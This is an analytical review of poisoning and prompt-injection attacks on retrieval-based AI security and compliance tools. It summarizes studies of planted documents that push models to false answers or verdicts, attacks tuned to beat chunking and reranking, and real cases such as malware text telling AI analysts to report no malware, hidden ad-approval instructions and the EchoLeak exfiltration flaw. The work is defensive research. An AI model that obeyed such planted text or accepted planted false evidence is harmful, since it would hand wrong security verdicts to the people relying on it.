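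The attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions when Zou and colleagues used a Wikipedia corpus of 21,015,324 passages, almost eight times as many. The number of planted passages among the five retrieved had a much larger effect. The table gives the success rate for one to five planted passages. MS-MARCO is a third question set, with passages from web pages.

| Planted passages among the five | Share of the retrieved text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
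|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 40% | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

In another test, the system retrieved 50 passages, about five of them planted. The attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high given how few of the passages were planted.

The effect of planted documents depends on their share of the retrieved passages, not their share of the corpus. A large corpus protects an answer only if it contains enough good passages on that question to compete for places in the prompt. ReCon also gives its model five passages, so one planted chunk among them would be a fifth of the evidence on a control, whether the policy set has 50 pages or 5,000.

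Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted. Planted texts appeared in the search results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. If a compliance tool behaved the same way, an auditor who sampled only controls that the attack had not targeted would miss it.

### One document per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planting five texts is unrealistic, because it takes more resources and is easier to detect than planting fewer. They also examined 50 Natural Questions items and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, so five planted texts would outnumber the genuine evidence.

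The CorruptRAG attack plants one text per question. In its creators' tests, it succeeded in 84% to 98% of attempts across the same three question sets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one text per question, succeeded in 52% to 83%.

One planted text in five is a 20% share, and the table above suggests a success rate of about 50% at that share. CorruptRAG succeeded much more often, and its success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages, which cut the planted share to about 3%. The planted share therefore only partly explains the success rate. The content of one planted text can outweigh many passages that contradict it or are irrelevant to the question.

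PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG poison the corpus with false evidence and don't rely on explicit commands. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a detector that caught 95% of ordinary injected instructions caught 10% of CorruptRAG's texts.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents another one-document attack. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. The four target models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, the size of model that ReCon runs.

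The highest of these rates come from a very unusual corpus. Each of the 100 questions had only one planted document, but all 100 documents went into the same index. For Natural Questions, that index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so almost half of it was planted. On average, 47% of the passages the model read were also planted, though some of these concerned other questions.

The MS-MARCO index, with 9,139 genuine passages, is a better guide. The search returned a planted document for only 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. Most failures happened at the search step, because the small models nearly always gave the planted document's answer once it reached the prompt.

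Lu and colleagues also tested CorruptRAG themselves. One variant succeeded in 28% to 58% of attempts and the other in 55% to 77%, compared with 84% to 98% in the original paper. The two papers used different models, corpora and scoring, so the gap doesn't show which is more accurate, but it does show that a success rate is hard to interpret without the details of its test.

Even within the ToxicRAG paper, results seem to depend heavily on chance. The main test gives 88% for Llama 3 on Natural Questions, while a later comparison of search models, with nominally the same settings, gives 71%. This 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack, which ranged from 0 to 11 points across the 12 comparisons. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each figure comes from a single run and that different attacks may have faced different questions. They do not claim statistical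 significance.

### Where the success rates fall

Most of these experiments used a simple search over short, ready-made passages. Three other studies made retrieval harder to manipulate. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes several of CorruptRAG's inventors, added more correct passages to the corpus. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut the documents into chunks and used a reranker, as ReCon does. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) combined search by meaning with keyword search.

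| Change to the retrieval | Attack | Success before | Success after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More correct passages (medium, then large expansion) | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11%, then 3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| More correct passages (medium, then large expansion) | CorruptRAG | 88% | 50%, then 20% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Chunking and reranking | PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% | Nie and colleagues |
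| Chunking and reranking | An attack designed for such a pipeline | 93% | 92% | Nie and colleagues |
| Keyword search added | Attacks tuned to search by meaning | 38% | 0% | Thornton |
| Keyword search added | Attacks tuned to both kinds of search | not given | 20–44% | Thornton |

Competition for places in the prompt explains the first two rows, which are for Natural Questions. In the original corpus, the search found only one correct passage for most questions. After the expansion it found several, which displaced planted texts or contradicted them. CorruptRAG held up better than PoisonedRAG but still failed four times in five in the largest corpus. The retrieval scores imply that the benchmark gave each attack about five planted texts per question, so CorruptRAG did worse there than in its own paper despite having more texts. The MS-MARCO results were less reassuring, because CorruptRAG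 still succeeded on 44% of questions after the large expansion.

The benchmark's starting figure for PoisonedRAG, 62%, is also well below the original 97%. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because they used GPT-4o-mini instead of PaLM 2, which Google had withdrawn. Across ten models, they found Anthropic's Claude resisted planted texts markedly better than the others.

Chunking weakens a planted document by splitting it up. Nie and colleagues found that with 128-character chunks, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. The reranker then removed more planted text because it favours passages that answer the question by themselves. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to between 12% and 17% on all three question sets and all six models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max.

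The attack that Nie and colleagues designed for chunking and reranking still succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the same test. Smaller chunks lowered the rate, but it stayed above 70% in every arrangement they tried. They assume the attacker has either open models of the same type as the victim's reranker or access to the reranker's scores. These results suggest that chunking and reranking stop attackers who ignore them but do little against those who have studied them. Preparing such an attack is easier against a tool like ReCon, which is built from openly available parts, than against a product with a secret design.

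Thornton's results show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Adding keyword search defeated all 50 attacks that relied on search by meaning, but attacks designed for both kinds of search regained much of that success. On a Wikipedia corpus, no attack succeeded with any kind of search, though 25 attempts are too few to rule out a true rate of around 10%. Zou and colleagues had reported 97% success with a different attack on claims from the same source, the fact-checking collection FEVER. Changing either the attack method or the corpus can move the success rate from near zero to near 100%.

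### How realistic are the attacks?

There are reasons for doubt beyond the search step. The attacker in these tests usually knows the question in advance and can add a document whenever needed. The correct answer is usually a name, a date or a short fact, which makes success easy to score. Few of the tests include a person who maintains the corpus and might notice a strange new document.

Many attack studies assume that the attacker knows the questions in advance, but not all do. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers whose main subject is an attack. In 42 of them, the attack begins with poisoning before retrieval. Of all 64, 33 fix the target in advance, and 31 aim at unknown records or at future questions that the attacker cannot list. Those 31 include attempts to extract private data, so the count overstates how many papers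 have tested false answers to unknown questions.

The attacker does not always need to know the exact wording of the user's question. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. It fell further, to between 52% and 72%, when an AI agent chose its own searches. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, attacks were also less effective when the system rewrote a question based on the earlier conversation. Systems that first assess whether a search is necessary were also harder to attack, because they sometimes answered without searching the poisoned corpus.

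Write access is harder to assess, because the experiments take it for granted. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and they mention insiders as a route into a company's private collection. Lu and colleagues simply leave the question of access outside their study. A published success rate therefore covers only the last two factors in the real risk:

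P(success) = P(document enters the corpus) × P(search finds it) × P(model follows it)

If one attempt in ten gets a document into the corpus, and the attack then succeeds 62% of the time, as ToxicRAG did on MS-MARCO, about 6% of attempts succeed overall. Nobody has measured how often attempts to get a document into the corpus succeed for security assessment tools.

The figures are also limited because they come from questions with short factual answers, such as who composed a song, while deciding whether a policy covers a control adequately takes judgement. The nearest published task is claim checking in FEVER, where the model uses retrieved passages to classify a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. This resembles checking whether a policy set supports the statement that a company masks personal data. PoisonedRAG changed 97% of the FEVER verdicts, in a test with a simple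 search and a model that is now several generations old. None of the rates in this section come from a leading model of late 2026.

### What carries over to a compliance corpus

The assumption that the attacker knows the question is much more likely to hold for compliance tools than for chatbots. Anyone can buy or download the main control frameworks. ReCon searches with the wording of each control, so an assessed party that has the standard can predict most of what the tool will look for. Every assessment covers the same 93 controls, whereas a chatbot's users may never ask the question that an attacker prepared for.

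Some parts of the corpus are easier to write to than others. An assessed party supplies its own policies and needs no special technique to plant a false sentence in one, because the search is meant to retrieve policy text. Few people can write to the framework library, so an attack success rate measured with unrestricted write access is weak evidence of the risk there.

Extra correct passages reduce the success rate, but they should protect better against a false fail than against a false pass. If a control is in place, several documents may mention it, such as a policy, a procedure or a training guide, and these would compete with a planted text that said otherwise. If a control is missing, the documents usually don't mention it, because few companies write down what they fail to do. In ReCon's data masking example, the policy didn't mention masking, so the retrieved chunks could not contradict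 a false statement that the company masked its data.

ReCon's search has the same two stages as the one Nie and colleagues tested, which is some reason to expect an unprepared attacker to succeed less often than the 97% in the original experiment. But ReCon's chunks hold almost 200 words, while the longest in Nie and colleagues' test were 512 characters, or fewer than 100 words. Longer chunks break up a planted passage less, so chunking alone may protect ReCon less than their study suggests.

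### Threat reports that conflict without an attacker

Corpora of threat reports contain wrong and contradictory statements even when nobody has planted any. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how models cope with such material, using both general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and models trained for security work. The tasks were closer to security assessment than quiz questions are, and ranged from adding background to an alert, through identifying the attacker and predicting the next step, to recommending a response.

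Meng and colleagues sorted the failures into three groups and reported each as a share of the whole dataset. Contradictory knowledge accounted for 35.93% with general models and 26.35% with security agents. Difficulty with new kinds of threat accounted for 33.72% and 31.05%, and misleading associations for 20.42% and 11.64%. The groups overlap because one case can show several problems.

Within the first group, the largest cause was reports that disagreed about an attack's circumstances (25.44% for general models and 18.77% for agents), followed by conflicts between old and recent evidence (17.53% and 9.66%). In one example, an agent read several feeds about the same incident and attributed it to two different criminal groups. Such errors could easily affect which controls a team chooses, since it may spend money defending against the wrong attackers.

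These figures do not measure corpus poisoning, because the conflicts came from ordinary sources. The only category close to deception, failures caused by technical traces that attackers had deliberately reused, accounted for 2.77% with general models and 0.85% with agents.

Two of the tasks are closer to what a tool would need to do against planted reports. One was to detect "false flags", traces left to make an attack look like someone else's work. The general models scored between 0.44 and 0.68 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and the security-trained models scored between 0.29 and 0.58.

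In the other task, the models rated the reliability of sources and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.91 and the weakest general model 0.63. The security-trained models scored between 0.54 and 0.74, so their specialised training did not make them better at this task. Meng and colleagues reduced the failure rates by filtering the retrieved material and constraining how the models reasoned about it.

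A planted report would join a corpus where sources already disagree and old advice is mixed with new. Contradictions between reports are therefore too common to be a reliable sign that somebody planted one of them.

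## When can the tool tell that a claim is false?

A planted document can reach the prompt and still fail if the model rejects its claim. To reject it, the model needs contradicting information, either elsewhere in the prompt or from its training. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studied which false claims AI security agents accept. The agents worked out how to exploit software vulnerabilities, a more technical job than judging a company's controls, but both jobs involve deciding whether a weakness is real, partly from documents that someone else wrote.

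### False write-ups for security agents

Security researchers often publish write-ups that explain step by step how an attack works. Park and colleagues gave an agent a searchable collection of 8,651 write-ups, then wrote false ones, each built around an untrue technical claim. They assumed an attacker who can publish on public websites but has no access to the agent, its model or the system under test.

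The main tests used 11 challenges from Dreamhack, a hacking-competition site whose challenges have few English write-ups. In some tests, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up along with the challenge's source code. In others, the agent had its normal tools and searched the collection itself. The researchers removed correct write-ups that would have competed with the false one. They counted a claim as believed if the agent's plan depended on something found only in the false write-up.

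When nothing competed with them, the false write-ups worked on all three model families. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted the false claims in all nine challenges they attempted, and Claude accepted them in all five it attempted. In four of the nine challenges, the agent dismissed a real vulnerability, the closest equivalent to a false pass in a compliance assessment. In the other five, it pursued an attack that could not work.

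In other tests, agents read a false write-up and rejected it. The search had usually ranked the write-up at or near the top of the results, so these attacks often failed because of the agent's reasoning rather than the search.

### Three levels of claim

Park and colleagues explain the difference by what the agent could use to refute a claim. They call the material at hand S, which includes source code and settings, and the model's own knowledge from training K. A claim then falls into one of three levels:

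- Level 1: S is enough to confirm or refute the claim. If a write-up says that a program checks every password, the source code can show that it doesn't. Agents almost always rejected false claims at this level.
- Level 2: S does not settle the claim, but K is enough to judge whether it is plausible. The outcome depends on the model.
- Level 3: neither S nor K is enough. Many of these claims concern how an outside component behaves in a particular version or setting. Agents almost always believed them.

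The level depends on the agent as well as the claim. The same claim may be at level 3 for one model, level 2 for a newer model with more knowledge, and level 1 for any agent that has the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, but even a better model cannot check a claim against a file it does not have.

### Results on real vulnerabilities

Park and colleagues also wrote false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities and tested them on Opus 4.6.

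| Vulnerabilities | Software | False claims believed |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 0 of 3 |
| Newer than the model's training data | React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Apache Tika | 7 of 7 |
| Newer than the training data, but the model knew the relevant part of the software | Redis | 0 of 1 |

An earlier model had accepted the Redis claim, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific details of how Redis isolates the scripts it runs. The severity of the vulnerabilities does not explain the results. On the standard scale from 0 to 10, the three well-documented vulnerabilities scored between 9.8 and 10, and the seven in the second group scored between 8.8 and 10.

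### How well the levels predict belief

The levels fit these results partly because the researchers assigned them after seeing the outcomes. The paper says they used both the evidence available on each claim and the observed pattern of belief. Redis is at level 2 because the newer model, Opus 4.6, rejected the claim. If it had believed the claim, Redis would presumably have joined the other seven at level 3. Since belief helped determine which claims were level 3, the results could hardly contradict the rule that agents believe level 3 claims. Assigning the levels before running the agents would be a stronger test.

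The set is also small. Opus 4.6 rejected four of the 11 claims, including all three about well-documented vulnerabilities. If documentation made no difference, the chance of that would be

4 / 165 ≈ 2.4%.

So luck is an unlikely explanation, but the researchers chose the vulnerabilities and wrote all the false claims, and the claims about recent software may have been more convincing. None of the 11 claims is at level 1, so this part of the study does not test whether agents reject false claims that they can check against material at hand. The paper reports each result as 0% or 100% without giving the number of runs.

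One of the hacking challenges fits the levels poorly. All three model families believed a false claim about the SQLite database in one test, but in another the agent rejected the claim after finding code that contradicted it. The paper still lists the claim among those that depend on outside behaviour, and does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps an agent can check a claim in practice only if it looks at the right code. None of the agents tried to inspect the exact version of a component or probe how it behaved, even though some had tools. A more persistent agent might have been able to check some level 3 claims.

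In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested the role of the model's knowledge without the same circularity. They asked about news events and grouped the events by date, so the models' answers could not affect the grouping. They gave each model a passage with a false answer, warned that the passage might be wrong, and told the model to give the answer it believed.

| Model | False answers adopted, events before the training cutoff | False answers adopted, events after it |
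|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% |

All five models adopted more false answers about events after the cutoff, as the levels predict, but three of them still adopted about 80% of the false answers about older events. A model can also take a false answer from a document for a question it answers correctly without one. The published figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 did this for about 63% of such questions.

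These are 2025 models and the questions are about general news, but newer models have a similar weakness. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models documents that contradicted facts in health, psychology and economics. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. In a multiple-choice test, the models mostly switched to the document's answer. Across this and two older question sets, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict.

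The models mentioned falsehoods less often when they were more plausible. In realistic writing tasks, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so a reviewer who saw only the final report would miss some of these conflicts.

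*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that models resist a contradicting sentence more after they have stated their own answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time when it came with the question, and 85.1% when the model had already answered. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. Once the models had answered, they also resisted more on well-known facts. The rates for sentences that came with the question probably overstate how gullible the models are, because nothing in the prompt asked whether the sentence was true, and some models may have treated it as a premise. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, the five models in the study followed the sentence between 6% and 71% of the time.

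### Two mitigations and where they stop working

Park and colleagues told the agent to separate the claims it could verify from those it could not, and not to treat unverified claims as fact. On five challenges with level 3 claims, this cut belief in those claims from 100% to zero or close to it. The agent only had to notice that nothing supported the claims, not prove them false, and return to the source code as another basis for its plan.

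Such caution can also lead a model to discard true information. Park and colleagues do not report how their instruction affected true claims that the agent could not verify. Lai and Huang measured this for a related instruction to check whether a passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to use it as the main basis for the answer. With true passages about older events, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

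The same instruction made matters worse when the passages were false. The share of false answers that o4-mini adopted about older events rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. A plausible false passage can pass a check for relevance and consistency, and the instruction told the model to rely on passages that passed. A different prompt warned that the passage might mislead and told the model to put its own knowledge first. It restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that each model had lost. The effect of an instruction to "verify" therefore depends on which source it tells the model to trust.

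The other mitigation in *Poisoned Playbooks* was to retrieve several documents and compare them. Park and colleagues report that this substantially reduced belief in false claims when correct documents were available, but they give no figures. This is plausible because extra correct passages also weakened the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. But comparison cannot help if all the documents repeat the same false claim or if only one document covers the subject.

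A BBC reporter published a page on a personal website about a made-up hot-dog-eating contest among technology journalists, with the reporter in first place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact, as the reporter recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Nobody else had written about the contest, so there was no other source to compare the page with.

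Both mitigations therefore depend on other evidence. Labelling a claim as unverified can make an agent cautious, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Park and colleagues argue this point without measuring it. Lai and Huang came closest to measuring it when they tested o4-mini on recent events, where the model had one false passage and usually no knowledge of its own. With the ordinary prompt, it adopted 82.3% of the false answers. The most effective alternative prompt only reduced this to 69.0%, even though every prompt allowed the model to say it lacked support for an answer.

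An organisation could restrict its tool to established sources. That works for an old vulnerability such as the one in Log4j, but established sources may not have covered a new one yet. Park and colleagues recommend treating a plan as provisional if it depends mainly on one claim that the agent cannot verify. They did not test either mitigation against an adaptive attacker.

### Why false evidence differs from injected instructions

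An assessment tool can ignore any instructions in a supplier's policy without checking whether the policy is true, because the supplier has no authority to instruct the customer's tool. The tool can't exclude false evidence by the same rule, because it has to accept some statements from the assessed party to have anything to assess. The sentence "we restored our backups last month" also reads the same whether or not it is true, so a filter would need information about the backups to tell the difference.

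The two problems overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift from blunt commands towards attacks that resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception. For a filter, detecting these attacks is "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the necessary context. The falsification attacks by Watson and colleagues also involve both problems, because they were instructions that read like corrections. A model that ignored every instruction in its evidence would resist those attacks, but it could still accept a policy that was untrue.

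A false account can mislead a model even if the model rejects commands. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware triage, found that a false but coherent account changed 30 of 35 Gemini 2.5 Pro verdicts from malicious to benign, while overt commands changed none. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never classified the same files as benign, but they often gave a less severe verdict or reported less confidence in a correct one.

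### The three levels in a compliance assessment

The table below illustrates how Park and colleagues' levels could apply to compliance, which their work did not cover. The examples are ordinary statements that an assessed party might make, and no study has tested them. The table assumes a tool that reads only policy documents, as ReCon does.

| Statement | What could contradict it | Level |
|---|---|---|
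| The policy requires encryption on laptops. | The policy itself | 1 |
| Login codes sent by text message resist phishing. | The model's general knowledge of security | 2 |
| Every laptop has encryption switched on. | The laptops' settings | 3 |
| Staff restored the backups successfully last month. | The log of the restoration, or the staff involved | 3 |

Even a level 1 statement can mislead a tool if the search misses the relevant paragraph or the model misreads the policy, as several of ReCon's models did with data masking.

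A level 3 claim about a new vulnerability, like those Park and colleagues studied, can move to level 2 after vendors and researchers publish more about it and later models are trained on that material. This is less likely for a compliance claim about a company's backups, because the results normally stay private. A newer model's training data will cover more about backups in general, but not whether this company restored its backups last month.

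Auditors can check a claim against more than documents. NIST's glossary entry for *assessment method* lists three ways to obtain evidence: examine, interview and test. A tool that only reads documents can only examine, whereas an auditor can also ask the administrator about the backups or watch a test restoration. A tool could gain some of this ability by checking live systems.

A company's own account of its security can be far from the truth, as an American case that involved no AI shows. In January 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its implementation of the controls in NIST SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP did not update the official record until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's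 *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. A tool that had only the reported score could not have detected the error, however capable its model was.

More evidence can turn a level 3 statement into a level 1 statement. If the prompt includes the log of the restoration, the tool can check the date and the result. But if the log also comes from the assessed party, the tool needs a record of its provenance. Without such evidence, the accurate finding is that the documents do not show whether the restoration took place. Neither of ReCon's two possible verdicts expresses that finding.

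## Have real security or compliance tools been attacked this way?

Attackers have tried prompt injection on security tools. Since 2025, researchers have found malware, web pages and marketing links containing text meant for AI systems, and have shown that an email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak data. None of these reports concerns a compliance or supplier-risk product, and none shows planted text changing a security verdict outside a test.

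The reports also differ in what they establish. Planted text in a malware sample shows only that somebody attempted an attack. A demonstration on a product shows that the product was vulnerable at the time, whether or not anyone attacked it. A warning may be based only on a product's design, as Snyk's warning about the supplier-risk skill was.

### Malware with text for AI analysts

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a malware sample called Skynet to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained a crude command for any AI model reading the code to drop its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the command and continued their analysis. Skynet looked like an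 unfinished prototype, since it set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point names no victims.

Koi, a software security company, found a similar attempt in November 2025 in a package on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. The package posed as an extension to a popular code-checking tool. It contained a line of text that the program never used, assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. Koi does not know whether this fooled any tool.

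The package did do harm, since it copied settings that often include passwords and access keys from developers' computers, and it had nearly 17,000 downloads. But the planted text may have had nothing to do with that harm. Another project had flagged an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package up for almost two years after that. Vulnerability databases listed the earlier version but not the new ones.

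Both of these attempts aimed for a clean verdict, but several malware authors in 2026 used text meant to make the model refuse or abandon the analysis. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public code packages. Schneier, in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an account of a related program called Hades. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that contained 38 fake system messages about errors and failures. The company links the program to North Korea. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a comment in a malicious script. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) attributes the script to a Russia-aligned group.

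| Malware | Reported by | Did the planted text work? | What the malware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud sample | Cohen | Some assistants refused in tests; no known case in everyday use | Runs hidden code when a developer installs an infected package |
| Hades | Schneier | Not known; it might work on poorly built scanners | Steals data through infected packages |
| macOS.Gaslight | SentinelLABS | Not known | Steals browser data and stored passwords, and gives its operator remote access |
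| Script with the GuardBreaker comment | ESET | Not known | Downloads further malware |

None of these reports traces a theft to the planted text. SC Media (2026) counts 473 affected package files in attacks related to Shai-Hulud since 1 June 2026. That figure measures how far the malware spread and doesn't show whether the text got past any AI scanners. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that no public report names a model or product that the GuardBreaker comment defeated.

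Of these sources, only Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, reports a test on a range of models. Each model received the Shai-Hulud file through its usual interfaces, such as a chat window or an API. Claude refused in every setup. Gemini refused through its API but identified the malware in its chat window. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model all identified the malware and pointed out the planted text.

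In the refusals, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before a separate safety filter replaced its answer. A model better at analysing malware could therefore fail the same way. Cohen adds that the results depend on the settings at the time and will change as companies adjust their filters.

Whether a refusal does harm depends on how the software around the model handles it. If a scanner treats "no answer" as "nothing found", it lets the file through. A compliance tool also needs a rule for refusals, because it could report a control with no verdict as a pass, a fail or a gap for a person to fill.

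By October 2026, Cisco's research group Talos had published *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), which calls the practice "AI-analysis evasion".

### Web pages that address AI reviewers

The attempt closest to an attack on a compliance review targeted AI systems that check advertisements. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told the AI systems to approve it and falsely stated that a compliance team had already validated the content. A similar false claim of authority misled Pandey and Bhujang's log tool.

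Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on one such page. It calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad reviewer, but also says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. It reports no customer losses either.

The article also describes a personal website whose hidden text told AI recruiters to rate the owner as extremely qualified. This is a real case similar to David C's hypothetical one, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV. Unit 42 does not say whether any recruiter's software read the page.

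Two large searches suggest that web pages containing planted instructions are rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Most followed a few templates, and the targets included search systems, customer-support agents and hiring software.

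Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 experiments to test whether 13 models would follow such instructions. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and rates were lower when the input kept the page's structure. The 8% is far below the 65.1% in Watson and colleagues' compliance study, perhaps partly because many real instructions are crude and copied from one another, while Watson and colleagues wrote theirs to fit each task.

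Google searched for instructions aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and Google judged these unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could reflect only a few pages.

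Google first looked for common phrases, so its search misses unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. Neither search covers documents that companies send each other privately, which is how they share most compliance evidence.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Microsoft (2026) found real businesses trying to influence AI recommendations. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stored this could favour the company in later conversations.

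Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 such requests from 31 companies. One of the companies, a security vendor, asked the assistant to remember it as an authority for research on security topics. Of the real cases, this comes closest to biasing advice on which controls to adopt. If it worked, someone who later asked the assistant how to protect a network might get the vendor's view without knowing why.

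Nobody has shown that this happened. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It did not measure whether anyone received a changed recommendation or bought anything as a result. The article's main example, a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on an assistant's biased advice, is hypothetical.

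### EchoLeak

Researchers demonstrated a weakness called EchoLeak in a deployed product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot uses RAG to answer questions based on a company's emails and files, so an outsider can get text into its input by sending an email. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that a single email could get past several of Microsoft's defences and send company data to an attacker who had no account on the system, without the user clicking on anything.

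Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered the flaw and told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to do anything.

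EchoLeak exposed data but did not distort an assessment. It is relevant because the malicious text arrived as ordinary business content, just as a supplier's answers reach an assessment tool. Li's hidden security certification and the BBC reporter's made-up contest more closely resemble attacks that produce a false verdict, though neither involved an assessment tool.

### Have the warnings come true?

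Check Point Research warned in June 2025 that attempts like Skynet would become more common and more sophisticated. Reports since then suggest that they have become more common. The prediction about sophistication is partly true, since the 38 fake messages in macOS.Gaslight are more elaborate than Skynet's single command. But more sophisticated attempts aren't necessarily more effective, and apart from Cohen's test, these reports contain little evidence of how well the newer ones work.

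Google similarly forecast in 2026 that attacks through web pages would grow because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work. Compliance products have had no earlier incident from which to project a trend.

### Why attacks on compliance tools could go unreported

Researchers found all the malware and web attempts in places where they routinely look, such as VirusTotal, npm, the public web and email traffic. Supplier questionnaires and internal policies are usually confidential, and security companies have no public collection of them to search. Hidden instructions could therefore be fairly common in these documents without outsiders noticing.

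A false pass also causes no immediate visible failure. Malware eventually does something on a computer, and another scanner may catch it. If a tool wrongly passes a supplier's backups, the report looks like a correct one, and the error may not show until the supplier needs the backups. Even then, investigators would probably ask why the backups failed and might never examine the AI tool that approved them a year earlier. MORSECORP's false score came to light only after an outside consultant assessed the company again.

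Vendors of compliance tools have little reason to disclose a successful attack, because it would cast doubt on the tool's earlier verdicts. Many of these tools run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can fix a flaw without telling customers. The public knows about EchoLeak because outside researchers found it, and both they and Microsoft disclosed it. A customer that discovers a hidden instruction in a supplier's file may prefer to drop the supplier quietly.

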